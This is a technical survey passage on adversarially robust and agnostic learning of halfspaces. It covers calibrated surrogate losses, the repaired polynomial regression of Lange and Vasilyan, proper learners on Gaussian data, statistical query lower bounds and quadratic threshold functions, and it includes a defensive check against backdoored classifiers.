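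The theorem's conditions conflict for ℓ2 perturbations in high dimension. If every input has length at most 1, the squared coordinates average at most 1/d. The data therefore have a standard deviation of at most 1/√d in some direction, so the density in that direction can't stay below a constant as d grows. For ℓ∞ perturbations there is no conflict, as the uniform distribution on the cube [−1, 1]^d shows. The square-root bound still holds without the length condition when the data are isotropic and log-concave. Scores in any direction have exponentially small tails, so the average loss on the wrongly classified inputs is still of order ρ, up to a factor log(1/OPT). The learner needs more examples and steps because the inputs are longer.

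### A loss with a ceiling

Zou and colleagues then replaced cross-entropy with a sigmoidal loss that never exceeds 2:

ℓ(z) = e^(−z/σ) if z > 0,

ℓ(z) = 2 − e^(z/σ) if z ≤ 0.

They set σ = r and divide the score by the dual norm of w, so the scale of w has no effect. An example with a wrong label now has a loss of at most 2, however far the input lies from the boundary.

For Gaussian data and ℓ2 perturbations, the three groups give a bound without a square root. The robust errors contribute at most 2 · OPT to the loss. On all other inputs, the loss falls by a factor of e with each additional distance r from the boundary, so these inputs together contribute at most the boundary volume, which is at most OPT. The best halfspace therefore has a loss of at most 3 · OPT. Every robust error has a loss of at least 1, so the halfspace that minimizes the loss has robust error at most 3 · OPT.

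Zou and colleagues prove that each step moves w closer to the best halfspace w⋆, on average, until the angle between them is of order r. They don't show that gradient descent finds the minimizer of the loss, because the loss is not convex. The slope of the loss is noticeable only on inputs in a slab within a few multiples of r of the current boundary. While the angle is much larger than r, most of these inputs lie well away from the boundary of w⋆. Correct labels on them move w towards w⋆ and wrong labels move it away. The slab contains only a fraction of order r of the data, so an opponent who can corrupt many more labels than that can reverse the direction w moves in.

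For this reason, the theorem requires the plain error of w⋆ to be at most of order r. The distribution must also be isotropic and satisfy the same two density conditions, but the inputs need not have bounded length. Once the angle is of order r, the plain error and the boundary volume are also of order r. OPT is at least of order r, so the robust error is O(OPT). When OPT = 0.01, for example, the robust error is at most a constant times 0.01.

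The algorithm uses a fresh example in each round and needs about d/(δ²r⁴) rounds to succeed with probability 1 − δ. With all constants set to one, that is about 3 trillion rounds for d = 784, r = 0.0125 and δ = 0.1. Halving the radius multiplies the count by 16. The guarantee applies to at least one of the iterates. The learner can find such an iterate by using the margin formula to measure each one's robust error on held-out data.

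### Powers of the dimension under ℓ∞ perturbations

For ℓ∞ perturbations, the guarantees in both theorems weaken by factors that depend on d. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors and uses OPT = 0.01 and d = 784.

| Loss | Perturbation | Bound on robust error | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | ℓ2 | √OPT | 0.1 |
| Sigmoidal | ℓ2 | OPT | 0.01 |
| Cross-entropy | ℓ∞ | d^(1/4) · √OPT + d^(1/2) · OPT | 0.81 |
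| Sigmoidal | ℓ∞ | d^(1/4) · ‖w⋆‖₂^(1/2) · OPT | 0.01 to 0.05 |

In the last row, w⋆ has ℓ1 norm 1. Its ℓ2 norm is 1 if all the weight is on one coordinate, and d^(−1/2) if the weights are equal in size, in which case the factor d^(1/4) cancels. For cross-entropy under ℓ∞ perturbations, the bound is better than guessing only when OPT is below about 0.005.

These factors appear because halfspaces no longer have similar boundary volumes. An ℓ∞ adversary can move an input to the boundary if its ℓ2 distance from the boundary is at most r‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, and ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ ranges from 1 to √d. On Gaussian data with d = 784 and r = 0.01, the boundary volume is 0.8 per cent for a halfspace that uses a single coordinate and 22 per cent for one with equal weights.

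A small error in direction can therefore reduce robustness much more than accuracy. If the learner's w makes an angle of 0.05 with a single-coordinate w⋆, the two halfspaces disagree on only 1.6 per cent of inputs. But if the error is spread evenly over the other 783 coordinates, the ratio of norms rises from 1 to 2.4, and the boundary volume rises from 0.8 to 1.9 per cent. Plain training does not discourage such a w, so perturbing the training examples matters more here than under ℓ2 perturbations.

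The sigmoidal theorem also has much stricter conditions for ℓ∞. The radius r must be at most of order d^(−3/4), and the plain error of w⋆ at most of order r/d. For d = 784, again with constants set to one, the radius can be at most about 0.0067, and at that radius at most about one label in 116,000 can be wrong. The paper's abstract gives the O(d^(1/4) · OPT) bound without these conditions, but the theorem covers only data whose labels are almost all correct.

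### When a surrogate loss tracks robust error

Cross-entropy and the sigmoidal loss are both surrogates for the number of robust errors. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, asked for which surrogates minimizing the loss also minimizes robust error. They studied a condition called calibration. A loss is calibrated if, at every input, any score with near-minimal expected loss also has near-minimal expected robust error.

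They proved that no convex loss is calibrated for halfspaces. Suppose the label of some input is a fair coin flip, the weight vector has length 1 and the radius is 0.1. A score above 0.1 or below −0.1 fails for one of the two labels, so the expected robust error is one half. A score between −0.1 and 0.1 fails for both labels, so the expected robust error is 1. For a convex loss φ, however,

½φ(s) + ½φ(−s) ≥ φ(0),

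so the expected loss is lowest at a score of 0, where the robust error is highest. Training on perturbed examples replaces φ(s) with φ(s − 0.1), which is still convex. The table shows the expected loss for several scores at this input.

| Quantity | Score 0 | Score 0.2 | Score 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust error at radius 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cross-entropy on perturbed input | 0.744 | 0.749 | 0.775 |
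| Sigmoidal loss on original input | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sigmoidal loss on perturbed input | 1.63 | 1.16 | 1.01 |

The sigmoidal loss on the original input is the same at every score, because ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = 2. Only the loss in the last row falls when the score moves out of the adversary's reach. Bao and colleagues therefore recommend nonconvex losses that penalize scores too close to zero. One of these is the shifted ramp loss, which falls in a straight line and then stays flat, like a hinge loss, but has a maximum value. In one of their examples with radius 0.1, training with this loss leaves 1.2 per cent of inputs within the adversary's reach. A shifted hinge loss leaves 10.4 per cent, although its halfspace makes fewer errors on unperturbed inputs.

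*Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022) extends the negative result to learners that may output any function. No convex loss on the score is calibrated for these learners either, nor are the ordinary sigmoid and ramp losses.

Convex losses can be calibrated when label probabilities stay away from 1/2, as under Massart noise. For cross-entropy without perturbations, the best score at an input whose label is + with probability η is ln(η/(1 − η)). This is above 0.1 when η is above 0.525, so at radius 0.1 the loss gives the wrong incentive only when the more likely label has probability below 0.525.

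The square-root guarantee for cross-entropy does not contradict these failures. It applies to one family of distributions and allows robust error far above OPT, whereas minimizing a calibrated loss must also minimize robust error at every input, however noisy the label.

### Calibration is not enough

A surrogate loss is consistent if, for every distribution, the robust error approaches OPT whenever the surrogate loss approaches its minimum. Calibration doesn't guarantee consistency for halfspaces, because a halfspace uses one weight vector for all inputs and can't choose the best score for each input separately. Bao and colleagues originally claimed that it did. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) gave a counterexample in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* and proved that no continuous surrogate is consistent without assumptions on the distribution. Bao and colleagues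 withdrew the claim in a corrigendum, which also corrected their definition of calibration and kept the result on convex losses.

Some calibrated losses are consistent under extra conditions. Awasthi and colleagues proved this for a ramp loss with halfspaces, roughly when a single halfspace attains the lowest possible surrogate loss. In their simulations, many calibrated losses were not consistent. Simulations in the corrigendum suggest that consistency also holds on two data sets outside the known conditions. Bao and colleagues describe a full characterization as an open problem.

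Consistency gives no rate, so a learner can bring the surrogate loss very close to its minimum while the robust error is still far from OPT. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions on the class of classifiers, there is no useful bound on the excess robust error in terms of the excess surrogate loss for convex losses or the sigmoid on perturbed inputs. It does give such bounds for a ramp-type loss with linear classifiers.

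The sigmoid can fail at the all-zero weight vector, even though the last row of the table looks right. This vector gives every input a score of 0, and no perturbation changes that, so its loss at the coin-flip input is 1, the lowest any classifier can reach there. Its robust error there is also 1, twice the minimum. Zou and colleagues avoid this case by dividing by the dual norm of w.

The hardness results for arbitrary labels limit what convex surrogates can guarantee. If the excess robust error shrank polynomially with the excess loss on every distribution for some convex loss, minimizing that loss would give a polynomial-time agnostic learner, which Daniely's and Tiegel's results rule out under their assumptions. Any useful guarantee for a convex loss must therefore restrict the distribution or have a weaker error bound, and the theorem on cross-entropy does both.

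### Proper learners within a constant factor

For ℓ2 perturbations and well-spread data, a plain proper learner can avoid most of these difficulties. According to *Privacy for Free in Efficient Agnostic Halfspace Learning* (2026), two methods reach plain error O(OPT₀) + ε in polynomial time on isotropic log-concave data, for boundaries through the origin. Pranjal Awasthi, Maria-Florina Balcan and Philip Long published the first, called localization, in 2017. It starts from a rough halfspace, minimizes a hinge loss on only the inputs in a narrow band around the boundary, and repeats with a narrower band. Scores inside the band are small, so one wrong label adds little to the loss, which removes the square root from the error bound. In 2020, Diakonikolas and others obtained the same bound by gradient descent on a nonconvex sigmoidal loss, an approach that Zou and colleagues adapted to perturbed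 examples.

By the slab argument, the output of either method has robust error O(OPT) + ε at every ℓ2 radius r up to a constant. This bound requires no relation between the plain error and r, unlike the sigmoidal theorem of Zou and colleagues. For Gaussian data, a proper learner from 2021 reaches plain error (1 + α) · OPT₀ + ε in polynomial time for any constant α > 0, and its robust error is at most (2 + α) · OPT + ε.

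Boundaries away from the origin are harder to learn, because one of the two labels may be rare. Suppose the best halfspace labels 1 per cent of inputs positive and 0.1 per cent of all labels are wrong. A learner that labels every input negative has an error of about 1 per cent, ten times that of the best halfspace. If the learner concentrates on a region that contains 5 per cent of the data and most of the positives, up to 2 per cent of the labels there may be wrong. A halfspace that fits the region well could also misclassify inputs outside it.

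Zheng solved this problem for all log-concave distributions with a density in d dimensions. The algorithm estimates the mean and covariance of the rare class from noisy labels, uses them to find a region where neither label is rare, and learns a halfspace there with a sigmoidal loss. The main geometric result is that a halfspace accurate enough within the region is also accurate outside it. The factor lost by restricting to a small region cancels when the bound is extended to the whole space, and the plain error is at most C · OPT₀ + ε, where OPT₀ now covers halfspaces with any threshold. Earlier polynomial-time learners for this problem had error of order √OPT₀, except on Gaussian data.

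On isotropic data, the robust error of Zheng's halfspace is therefore at most C · OPT₀ + ε + 2r. The last term can't always be absorbed into OPT, because a constant classifier has no boundary. If every label is negative and the inputs are uniform on the cube, the learner may return a halfspace that labels a slice of mass ε at one face positive. Its plain error is ε, but at r = 0.1 its robust error is ε + 0.029, compared with 0 for the constant classifier. On Gaussian data the slice lies in the thin tail, and for ε = 0.001 the extra robust error is only about 0.0004.

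Zheng's non-robust guarantee also holds when the mean and covariance are unknown, however stretched the distribution is, but the robust guarantee doesn't extend in the same way. If the standard deviation in some direction is 0.01, practically every Gaussian input lies within distance 0.1 of a boundary through the centre perpendicular to that direction.

In *Robust Learning of Multi-Index Models under Logconcave Distributions via Weak Partial Learners*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2026) use "robust" to mean tolerant of wrong labels. For halfspaces with any threshold on log-concave data, they achieve plain error of order OPT₀ up to logarithmic factors in polynomial time, or C · OPT₀ + ε in time quasi-polynomial in 1/ε. Their method, which also learns functions of several halfspaces, divides the space into many convex regions and combines low-degree polynomials fitted to them. Its output need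 not be a halfspace, so the slab argument does not apply.

On discrete data, even a proper learner can fail to be robust. Suppose each coordinate is −1 or +1 with equal probability. Every input is at ℓ2 distance 1 from the boundary of the halfspace sign(x₁), but half of all inputs lie exactly on the boundary of sign(x₁ + x₂). For this distribution, the polynomial-time learner of Chandrasekaran and colleagues has plain error of order OPT₀^(1/25) + ε. With constants set to one, this bound is better than random guessing only if OPT₀ is below about 3 × 10⁻⁸, though they say the exponent may be improvable.

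On Gaussian data, *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) removes the constant factor with a proper learner that has plain error OPT₀ + ε. The learner is much slower, running in time d^O(1/ε²).

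## Well-spread data: matching the best halfspace's error with a repaired polynomial

In this section, OPT is the smallest plain error of any halfspace, with any threshold. A bound of C · OPT on plain error can be weak. If OPT is 20 per cent and C is 3, the bound is 60 per cent, which is worse than guessing. A stronger goal is plain error OPT + ε together with small boundary volume, since the robust error is at most the sum of the two.

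On well-spread data, every halfspace has boundary volume O(r), so a proper learner automatically satisfies the second property. But the classic algorithm for error OPT + ε outputs a polynomial threshold function (PTF), the sign of a polynomial, and its boundary can pass close to most inputs. In 2025, Lange and Vasilyan found a way to repair this output.

### Polynomial regression

Adam Kalai, Adam Klivans, Yishay Mansour and Rocco Servedio published the classic algorithm, polynomial regression, in 2008. It has two steps.

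1. Find the polynomial p of degree k that minimizes the average of |p(x) − y| over the sample.
2. Pick a threshold t between −1 and 1, and output sgn(p(x) − t).

Suppose p(x) = 0.6 and the label is +1. A random threshold t gives the wrong answer when it exceeds 0.6, which has probability 0.2. In general, this probability is at most |p(x) − y|/2, so the error averaged over thresholds is at most half the average of |p(x) − y|. For a halfspace h with error OPT, the average of |h(x) − y| is 2 · OPT. If some polynomial is within ε of h on average, regression finds a p for which the average of |p(x) − y| is at most about 2 · OPT + ε, and rounding p then gives an error of at most about OPT + ε/2.

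A polynomial of degree k in d variables has about d^k coefficients, so the amount of computation depends on the degree needed to approximate a halfspace. Along the direction w, the polynomial must rise from −1 to +1 within a width of about ε, because inputs in that interval count as errors. Rising this fast and then staying flat out to a distance W requires a degree of about W/ε. Beyond W, the polynomial grows like a k-th power. The Gaussian tail, which is about e^(−W²/2), cancels this growth only if W² is at least of order k. Setting k = W/ε and W² = k gives W = 1/ε and k = 1/ε².

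For Gaussian data, degree O(1/ε²) is enough. Lange and Vasilyan use degree O(log²(1/ε)/ε²) for all isotropic log-concave data with subgaussian tails (tails no heavier than a Gaussian's), including the uniform distribution on a cube. The number of examples and the running time are d^Õ(1/ε²), where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. For d = 784 and ε = 0.1, with constants and logarithms set to one, this is 784¹⁰⁰, or about 10²⁸⁹.

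The regression objective measures only the fit to the labels, so it places no limit on the boundary volume. For example, the sign of the product x₁x₂⋯xₙ with n = 1/ε² is a PTF of the degree that regression uses. Changing the sign of any one coordinate flips the answer, so the distance from x to the boundary is the smallest |xⱼ|. With ε = 0.1 there are 100 coordinates, and each lies within 0.01 of zero with probability 0.8 per cent. At radius 0.01, the adversary can flip the answer on 55 per cent of Gaussian inputs, compared with 0.8 per cent for a halfspace through the origin. The boundary volume at radius ε² is roughly the same for every small ε.

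### A corrector that relabels isolated points

One would like to add a limit on the boundary volume to the regression. However, checking such a limit means finding the largest and smallest values of a polynomial on a ball, which is NP-hard in general, as Lange and colleagues point out. Random perturbations are much easier to handle, because sampling is enough to estimate their effect. Lange and Vasilyan therefore work with the local noise sensitivity of a classifier g at x,

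φ(x) = Pr[ g(x + 10r·z) ≠ g(x) ], with z a standard Gaussian vector.

The noise sensitivity of g is the average of φ(x) over the data. An input is isolated if φ(x) is above 0.8, which means most of its random neighbours have the opposite label. The isolation probability is the share of inputs that are isolated.

The repair is a local corrector, which computes the corrected label of one input at a time by querying g at nearby points. It returns −g(x) if x is isolated and g(x) otherwise.

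Suppose g labels an input + when x₁ > 0, except in the slab 1 < x₁ < 1.001, where it outputs −. The slab contains only 0.024 per cent of Gaussian inputs, but it makes about 0.5 per cent of Gaussian inputs vulnerable at radius 0.01. Noise with standard deviation 0.1 along x₁ moves an input in the slab out of it with probability 0.996, so the corrector relabels the whole slab. Near the true boundary x₁ = 0, φ never rises above about one half, so the corrector changes nothing there.

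The corrected classifier is robust at every x with φ(x) ≤ 0.1. Suppose g(x) = +1, and let x′ be within distance r of x. The Gaussian noise distributions centred at x and x′ have means at most a tenth of a standard deviation apart, so the probability of any event differs between them by at most 0.05. At most 10 per cent of the noise around x lands on negative points, so at most 15 per cent of the noise around x′ does.

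- If g(x′) = +1, then φ(x′) is at most 0.15, and the corrector keeps the label +1.
- If g(x′) = −1, then φ(x′) is at least 0.85, and the corrector changes the label to +1.

In both cases x′ gets the same label as x. The gaps from 0.15 to 0.8 and from 0.8 to 0.85 allow for small errors in estimating φ.

Noise sensitivity controls the boundary volume after correction because, by Markov's inequality, the share of inputs with φ(x) > 0.1 is at most ten times the noise sensitivity. The corrector changes only the labels of isolated inputs, so the isolation probability controls accuracy.

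The corrector can't repair every PTF. For the product of 100 coordinates at r = 0.01, the noise flips each coordinate's sign with probability 3.2 per cent on average, and the label changes when an odd number of signs flip, so the noise sensitivity is 0.499. At every input φ is at most one half, so no input is isolated, the corrector changes no labels, and 55 per cent of inputs stay vulnerable. The regression itself must therefore rule out polynomials like this one.

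### Regression under noise-sensitivity constraints

To apply the same ideas to a real-valued polynomial, Lange and Vasilyan define φ(x) for p as half the average of |p(x) − p(x + 10r·z)|, which agrees with the first definition when p takes only the values ±1. Their program minimizes the average of |p(x) − y| subject to two constraints:

- the average of φ(x) is at most 100r + ε;
- the average of 10 · max(0, φ(x) − 0.6) is at most ε.

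The first constraint limits the noise sensitivity. The second replaces a direct bound on the isolation probability, which is a count and so not convex. The quantity it averages is at least 1 wherever φ(x) ≥ 0.7, so at most a fraction ε of the sample can have a φ that large. Both constraints are convex in the coefficients of p, because each |p(x) − p(x + 10r·z)| is the absolute value of a linear function of those coefficients. A solver can handle both constraints with a fixed set of Gaussian draws for z.

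The polynomial that imitates the best halfspace satisfies these constraints, up to constants in front of ε. The halfspace itself has φ(x) ≤ 1/2 everywhere, because at least half of the noise leaves x on the same side of the boundary, so the second quantity is exactly zero. Its noise sensitivity is at most 60r by the paper's estimate, and about 3.2r for Gaussian data and a boundary through the origin. The polynomial is within O(ε) of the halfspace on the data, and also on the data plus noise, because adding Gaussian noise to a subgaussian log-concave distribution gives another such distribution. So its values of the two quantities are within O(ε) of the halfspace's. The best polynomial that satisfies the constraints therefore still has error OPT + O(ε) after rounding.

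### Four thresholds on four slices

For a random threshold t, the error and noise sensitivity of sgn(p(x) − t) are small on average. But the learner needs one classifier that satisfies all the bounds at once, and there may be no threshold that gives one. Suppose the threshold −0.5 gives error 10 per cent and noise sensitivity 8 per cent, while 0.5 gives 20 and 2 per cent. The averages are 15 and 5 per cent, but neither threshold achieves both. Lange and colleagues note that most thresholds are within a factor of ten of every average, but that only gives error O(OPT) again.

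Using each threshold on half of the inputs would meet both targets. In general, the average over about 100/ε² random thresholds has the required properties with high probability, so one could divide the space into that many slices and use a different threshold in each. However, the adversary can push an input near the edge of a slice into a slice with another threshold. At ε = 0.1 there would be 10,000 slices. Most inputs would lie in slices less than 0.001 wide, so even an adversary with radius 0.001 could push nearly every input across an edge.

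Four slices are enough, by a theorem that Constantin Carathéodory published in 1907. Each threshold corresponds to a point in three-dimensional space whose coordinates are its error, noise sensitivity and isolation probability. The average of 10,000 such points lies inside the solid that they span, and every point of a three-dimensional solid of this kind is a weighted average of at most four of its corners. The algorithm tries every set of four thresholds and solves a small linear program for the weights w₁, …, w₄. (One linear program over all 10,000 weights would also do, since a corner solution has at most four nonzero weights.)

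The learner must now divide the space so that the i-th slice contains a share wᵢ of the inputs that the i-th threshold gets wrong and the same share of the inputs on which that threshold is robust. Lange and Vasilyan project all inputs onto a random direction u and cut the line into four intervals with Gaussian probabilities w₁, …, w₄. In high dimensions, almost any large set of inputs looks Gaussian when projected onto a random direction, so each interval gets the right share of all eight sets (two per threshold). The algorithm first estimates the average position of each set and chooses u perpendicular to all these averages, because a set that lies mostly on one side of the origin along u would not be cut in the right proportions. It also checks the shares on fresh data.

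The final classifier applies the corrected version of the i-th threshold function in the i-th slice. The three cuts add at most 6r to the boundary volume, or 2.4r on Gaussian data.

This step requires ε ≥ d^(−1/7). With constants set to one, ε = 0.1 requires at least 10 million dimensions, and 784-pixel images require ε of at least about 0.39. In 2026, Lange and colleagues replaced this step with a result about dividing a necklace fairly. A necklace with beads of several colours can be cut so that each part gets its intended share of every colour, using a number of cuts that depends only on the numbers of colours and parts. Here the eight sets are the colours and the projected inputs are the beads. The new method works for any distribution of inputs, so it doesn't rely on projections looking Gaussian.

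### The guarantee

The theorem gives, with high probability, a classifier with

plain error ≤ OPT + O(ε) and boundary volume ≤ O(r + ε),

in time d^O(log²(1/ε)/ε²), the same as regression without the repair. Its robust error is therefore at most OPT + O(r + ε). Choosing ε = r makes this OPT + O(r), at a cost of d^Õ(1/r²).

When ε is much smaller than r, the written proof has a gap in its bound on plain error. Suppose p(x) = 0.3 at some input while p is 0.9 at nearly all of its random neighbours. Then φ(x) is 0.3, well within the second constraint. But for the 30 per cent of thresholds that lie between 0.3 and 0.9, the rounded classifier makes x isolated, and the corrector changes its label. The proof bounds φ(x) averaged over thresholds, which doesn't limit how often the corrector changes labels in this way. The noise-sensitivity constraint limits this to O(r + ε), so the argument establishes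 only plain error OPT + O(r + ε). The gap doesn't affect the bound on robust error.

The constants in the proof are large. It allows a noise sensitivity of 200r after rounding, and Markov's inequality loses another factor of ten, so the bound on the boundary volume is about 2,000r, which is informative only for r below 0.0005. A Gaussian halfspace has a boundary volume of 0.8r, so a tighter analysis could probably give a much smaller constant.

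The classifier is also slow to evaluate. Each evaluation computes polynomials with d^Õ(1/ε²) terms, whereas a halfspace needs d multiplications. To make the output deterministic, the learner fixes one set of random draws. This set is large enough to estimate φ accurately for every input and every PTF of that degree at once, which multiplies the computation again.

The method also depends on halfspaces having no isolated points. If a classifier's positive inputs form a band much thinner than the noise, every input in the band is isolated and the corrector erases the band. Lange and colleagues therefore needed a different method to extend the result to all classifiers with small boundary volume.

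### Checking robustness without trusting the trainer

In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that a dishonest training service can plant a hidden backdoor in a classifier, which makes it possible to change the classifier's answer on any input with a tiny perturbation. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish such a classifier from an honestly trained one, even given the classifier's full description.

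Lange and Vasilyan's classifiers have a fixed format, which makes a check possible. The service hands over the polynomial's coefficients, the four thresholds, the direction u and the three cuts. The user builds the classifier from these numbers with the standard corrector, rejects if the result differs from the classifier that the service supplied, and then tests each input x:

1. Find the slice that contains x, and reject if x is within r of a cut.
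2. Compute φ(x) for that slice's threshold function, and reject if it is above 0.1 − ε.
3. Otherwise accept.

If the user accepts x, no perturbation of length up to r changes the answer, even if the polynomial contains a backdoor. This follows from the argument about two Gaussian clouds, which holds for any PTF, however the service chose its coefficients. If the service trained honestly, the user accepts all but an O(r + ε) fraction of inputs.

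The test rejects many robust inputs. For Gaussian data and a halfspace through the origin, φ(x) ≤ 0.1 holds only at distances above 12.8r from the boundary, so the user would reject a fraction of about 10r of the inputs, although only 0.8r are vulnerable. At r = 0.001, these fractions are 1 per cent and 0.08 per cent.

A guarantee without exceptions requires computing φ(x) without random sampling. Lange and Vasilyan obtain this by assuming P = BPP, the widely believed conjecture that any decision problem solvable in polynomial time with randomness can also be solved in polynomial time without it. Without the conjecture, the user can draw the random samples and build the classifier, and the check is then sound except with a small probability over those draws. The user never needs the training data, but has to trust the service that the error is close to OPT. With labelled test data, the user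 could estimate the error, but not how far it is above the best halfspace's.

Lange and colleagues describe a related defence that needs no test. The user labels fresh Gaussian inputs with the suspect classifier and trains a robust replacement on them. The replacement has small boundary volume whether or not the original had a backdoor, which limits what any backdoor can achieve. It agrees closely with the original only if a robust function approximates the original well.

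### Proper learning on Gaussian data

Proper learners with error OPT + ε need no corrector, and they exist for Gaussian data. Ilias Diakonikolas, Daniel Kane and others gave the first fast one in 2021. Its main idea is to use the polynomial only to find the directions that matter.

1. Fit a polynomial P of degree about 1/ε⁴ to the labels by least squares.
2. Compute the matrix M, the average of ∇P(x)∇P(x)ᵀ. Its eigenvectors with large eigenvalues are the directions along which P changes most. Let V be the space that they span.
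3. Try all halfspaces, on a fine grid, whose weight vectors lie in V, and keep the most accurate.

The running time is d^O(1/ε⁴) + (1/ε)^O(1/ε⁶). The polynomial has degree 1/ε⁴ because least squares penalizes squared errors. If a polynomial rises from −1 to +1 over a width s, its average absolute error is about s, but its root-mean-square error is about √s. Reducing the root-mean-square error to ε requires s = ε², and a rise that steep requires degree 1/s² = 1/ε⁴.

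*Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* reduces the time to d^O(1/ε²) + (1/ε)^O(1/ε^2.5). It replaces squared error with the logistic loss, whose slope never exceeds 1, so the polynomial only needs to be close to the halfspace in average absolute error, and degree O(1/ε²) is enough for that. It also adds a penalty of about ε^1.5 times the sum of the square roots of the eigenvalues of M. The zero polynomial has loss ln 2 and no penalty, so the minimizer's objective is at most ln 2 and its sum is at most of order 1/ε^1.5. Each direction in V has an eigenvalue of at least order ε² and adds at least order ε to the sum, so V has at most about 1/ε^2.5 dimensions, which gives the second term of the running time.

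The proof that V contains a good weight vector is by contradiction. If the best halfspace's weight vector has a component outside V, averaging the halfspace over that direction gives a mixture of halfspaces with weight vectors in V and various thresholds. If this mixture fitted the labels much worse than the best halfspace, adding to P a small multiple of a polynomial that approximates the difference between the two would lower the objective, contradicting the fact that P is almost optimal. So at least one halfspace in the mixture is nearly as good as the best.

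The table sets the constants to one and uses d = 784 and ε = 0.1.

| Learner | Data | Boundary volume | Running time | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial regression | Gaussian | no bound | d^O(1/ε²) | 10²⁸⁹ |
| Repaired polynomial (2025) | subgaussian log-concave | O(r + ε) | d^O(log²(1/ε)/ε²) | about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ |
| Proper learner (2021) | Gaussian | at most 0.8r | d^O(1/ε⁴) + (1/ε)^O(1/ε⁶) | 10^1,000,000 |
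| Proper learner (2026) | Gaussian | at most 0.8r | d^O(1/ε²) + (1/ε)^O(1/ε^2.5) | 10³¹⁶ |

All of these running times are too long for any computer, so the comparison matters only for how they grow. For ε of at least 1/log d, the 2026 proper learner has the same running time as regression. For ε below 1/log² d, its second term dominates and regression is faster, with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε^2.5 in the exponent.

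On Gaussian data, the proper learner has largely replaced the repaired polynomial. The repaired polynomial has the smaller exponent only when 1/√ε exceeds log(1/ε) · log d. With the condition ε ≥ d^(−1/7) and constants set to one, this requires ε below about 5 × 10⁻⁷ and at least 10⁴⁴ dimensions.

The repair is still useful for data that is well spread but not Gaussian. Both proper learners rely on properties specific to the Gaussian distribution, such as being able to resample an input along one direction without affecting the others. Lange and Vasilyan noted in 2025 that for general subgaussian log-concave data, including the uniform distribution on a cube, no one knew a proper learner with error OPT + ε and running time 2^o(d). Their method is both accurate and robust on such data, and it runs in time polynomial in d for each fixed ε.

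### The statistical query lower bound

Papers from 2020 and 2021 give strong evidence that the exponent 1/ε² is necessary. They prove a lower bound of d^Ω(1/ε²) for statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through estimated averages.

Michael Kearns introduced this model in the 1990s. The learner chooses a function q(x, y) with values between −1 and 1 and a tolerance τ, and receives the average of q(x, y) over the distribution, with an error of up to τ that an opponent may choose, but never sees individual examples. Estimating an average to within τ from real data takes about 1/τ² examples, so a smaller tolerance corresponds to a larger sample. The bound means that learning halfspaces on Gaussian data to error OPT + ε requires either d^Ω(1/ε²) queries or a tolerance as small as d^(−Ω(1/ε²)).

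The hard cases are built on a limit of polynomial regression. No polynomial of degree much below 1/ε² comes within ε of the sign function on Gaussian data. By linear programming duality, there is therefore a function g, with values between −1 and 1, that has zero correlation with every such polynomial and a correlation of at least ε with the sign function. Each input x gets a random label whose average is g(⟨w, x⟩), where w is a secret direction. The halfspace sgn(⟨w, x⟩) then beats guessing by about ε/2, but the average of the label times any low-degree polynomial is zero for every w, so it carries no information about w. A query with a high-degree function can detect directions close to the one it tests, but there are so many nearly perpendicular directions that the learner needs an enormous number of queries to find w.

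Polynomial regression, gradient descent on any smooth loss, and the eigenvector method of the proper learners all fit the statistical query model. The bound also holds for improper learners and robust learners. So for statistical query algorithms on this kind of data, requiring a robust output raises the exponent by at most logarithmic factors.

The bound does not cover every algorithm. The standard exception is Gaussian elimination, which efficiently learns parities from clean labels, while every statistical query learner needs exponentially many queries for that task. No one knows a comparable method for halfspaces with arbitrary labels. *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* also cites running-time lower bounds that rest on cryptographic assumptions and apply to all efficient algorithms.

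The lower bound applies only to error OPT + ε on Gaussian data, so it does not affect learners with error O(OPT), which run in polynomial time. It also leaves open whether the second term in the proper learner's running time, (1/ε)^O(1/ε^2.5), is necessary, and whether learning is easier on a particular non-Gaussian distribution, such as the uniform distribution on a cube.

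## Curved boundaries: where robust learning becomes harder than ordinary learning

For halfspaces with correct labels, robust learning takes little more computation than ordinary learning. The worst perturbation lowers every score by the same amount, γ‖w‖⋆, which a linear or cone program can include in its constraints. This works only because the boundary is flat. With a curved boundary, the worst perturbation depends on the input, and finding it can be harder than learning the classifier.

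### Quadratic boundaries

A degree-2 polynomial threshold function (PTF) labels an input by the sign of

q(x) = Σ aᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + Σ bᵢxᵢ + c.

A quadratic classifier labels x by the sign of a degree-2 polynomial q(x), and its boundary can be an ellipsoid, a saddle or a pair of planes. With correct labels and no adversary, it is as easy to learn as a halfspace. If we treat every product xᵢxⱼ as an extra input coordinate, q becomes linear, so a linear program can find coefficients that label the whole sample correctly. For images with 784 pixels, q has 308,505 coefficients.

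Now suppose an ℓ∞ adversary can change each coordinate by up to r. For a perturbation u,

q(x + u) = q(x) + (a linear function of u that depends on x) + Σ aᵢⱼuᵢuⱼ.

The adversary has to maximize or minimize a quadratic function over a cube. This is a quadratic program that includes Max-Cut as a special case. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a given degree-2 polynomial threshold function (PTF) is robust at a given input.

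The set of robust classifiers is still convex because, for any fixed u, the requirement that q labels x + u correctly is linear in the coefficients of q. The ellipsoid method could therefore search for a robust q, as it does for halfspaces, if it had a procedure for finding a perturbation on which a candidate fails. Awasthi and colleagues designed a procedure that does this approximately, at a somewhat larger radius.

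### An attack that uses a larger radius

The procedure assigns each number uᵢ a vector vᵢ of length at most r. It then replaces each product uᵢuⱼ with the inner product ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩, and each uᵢ that appears alone with ⟨vᵢ, v₀⟩, where v₀ is a fixed unit vector. The result is a semidefinite program, a type of convex program solvable in polynomial time. Every real perturbation corresponds to the vectors vᵢ = uᵢv₀, so the program's maximum is at least as large as the adversary's. If the program's maximum is too small to change the label, no attack exists at radius r.

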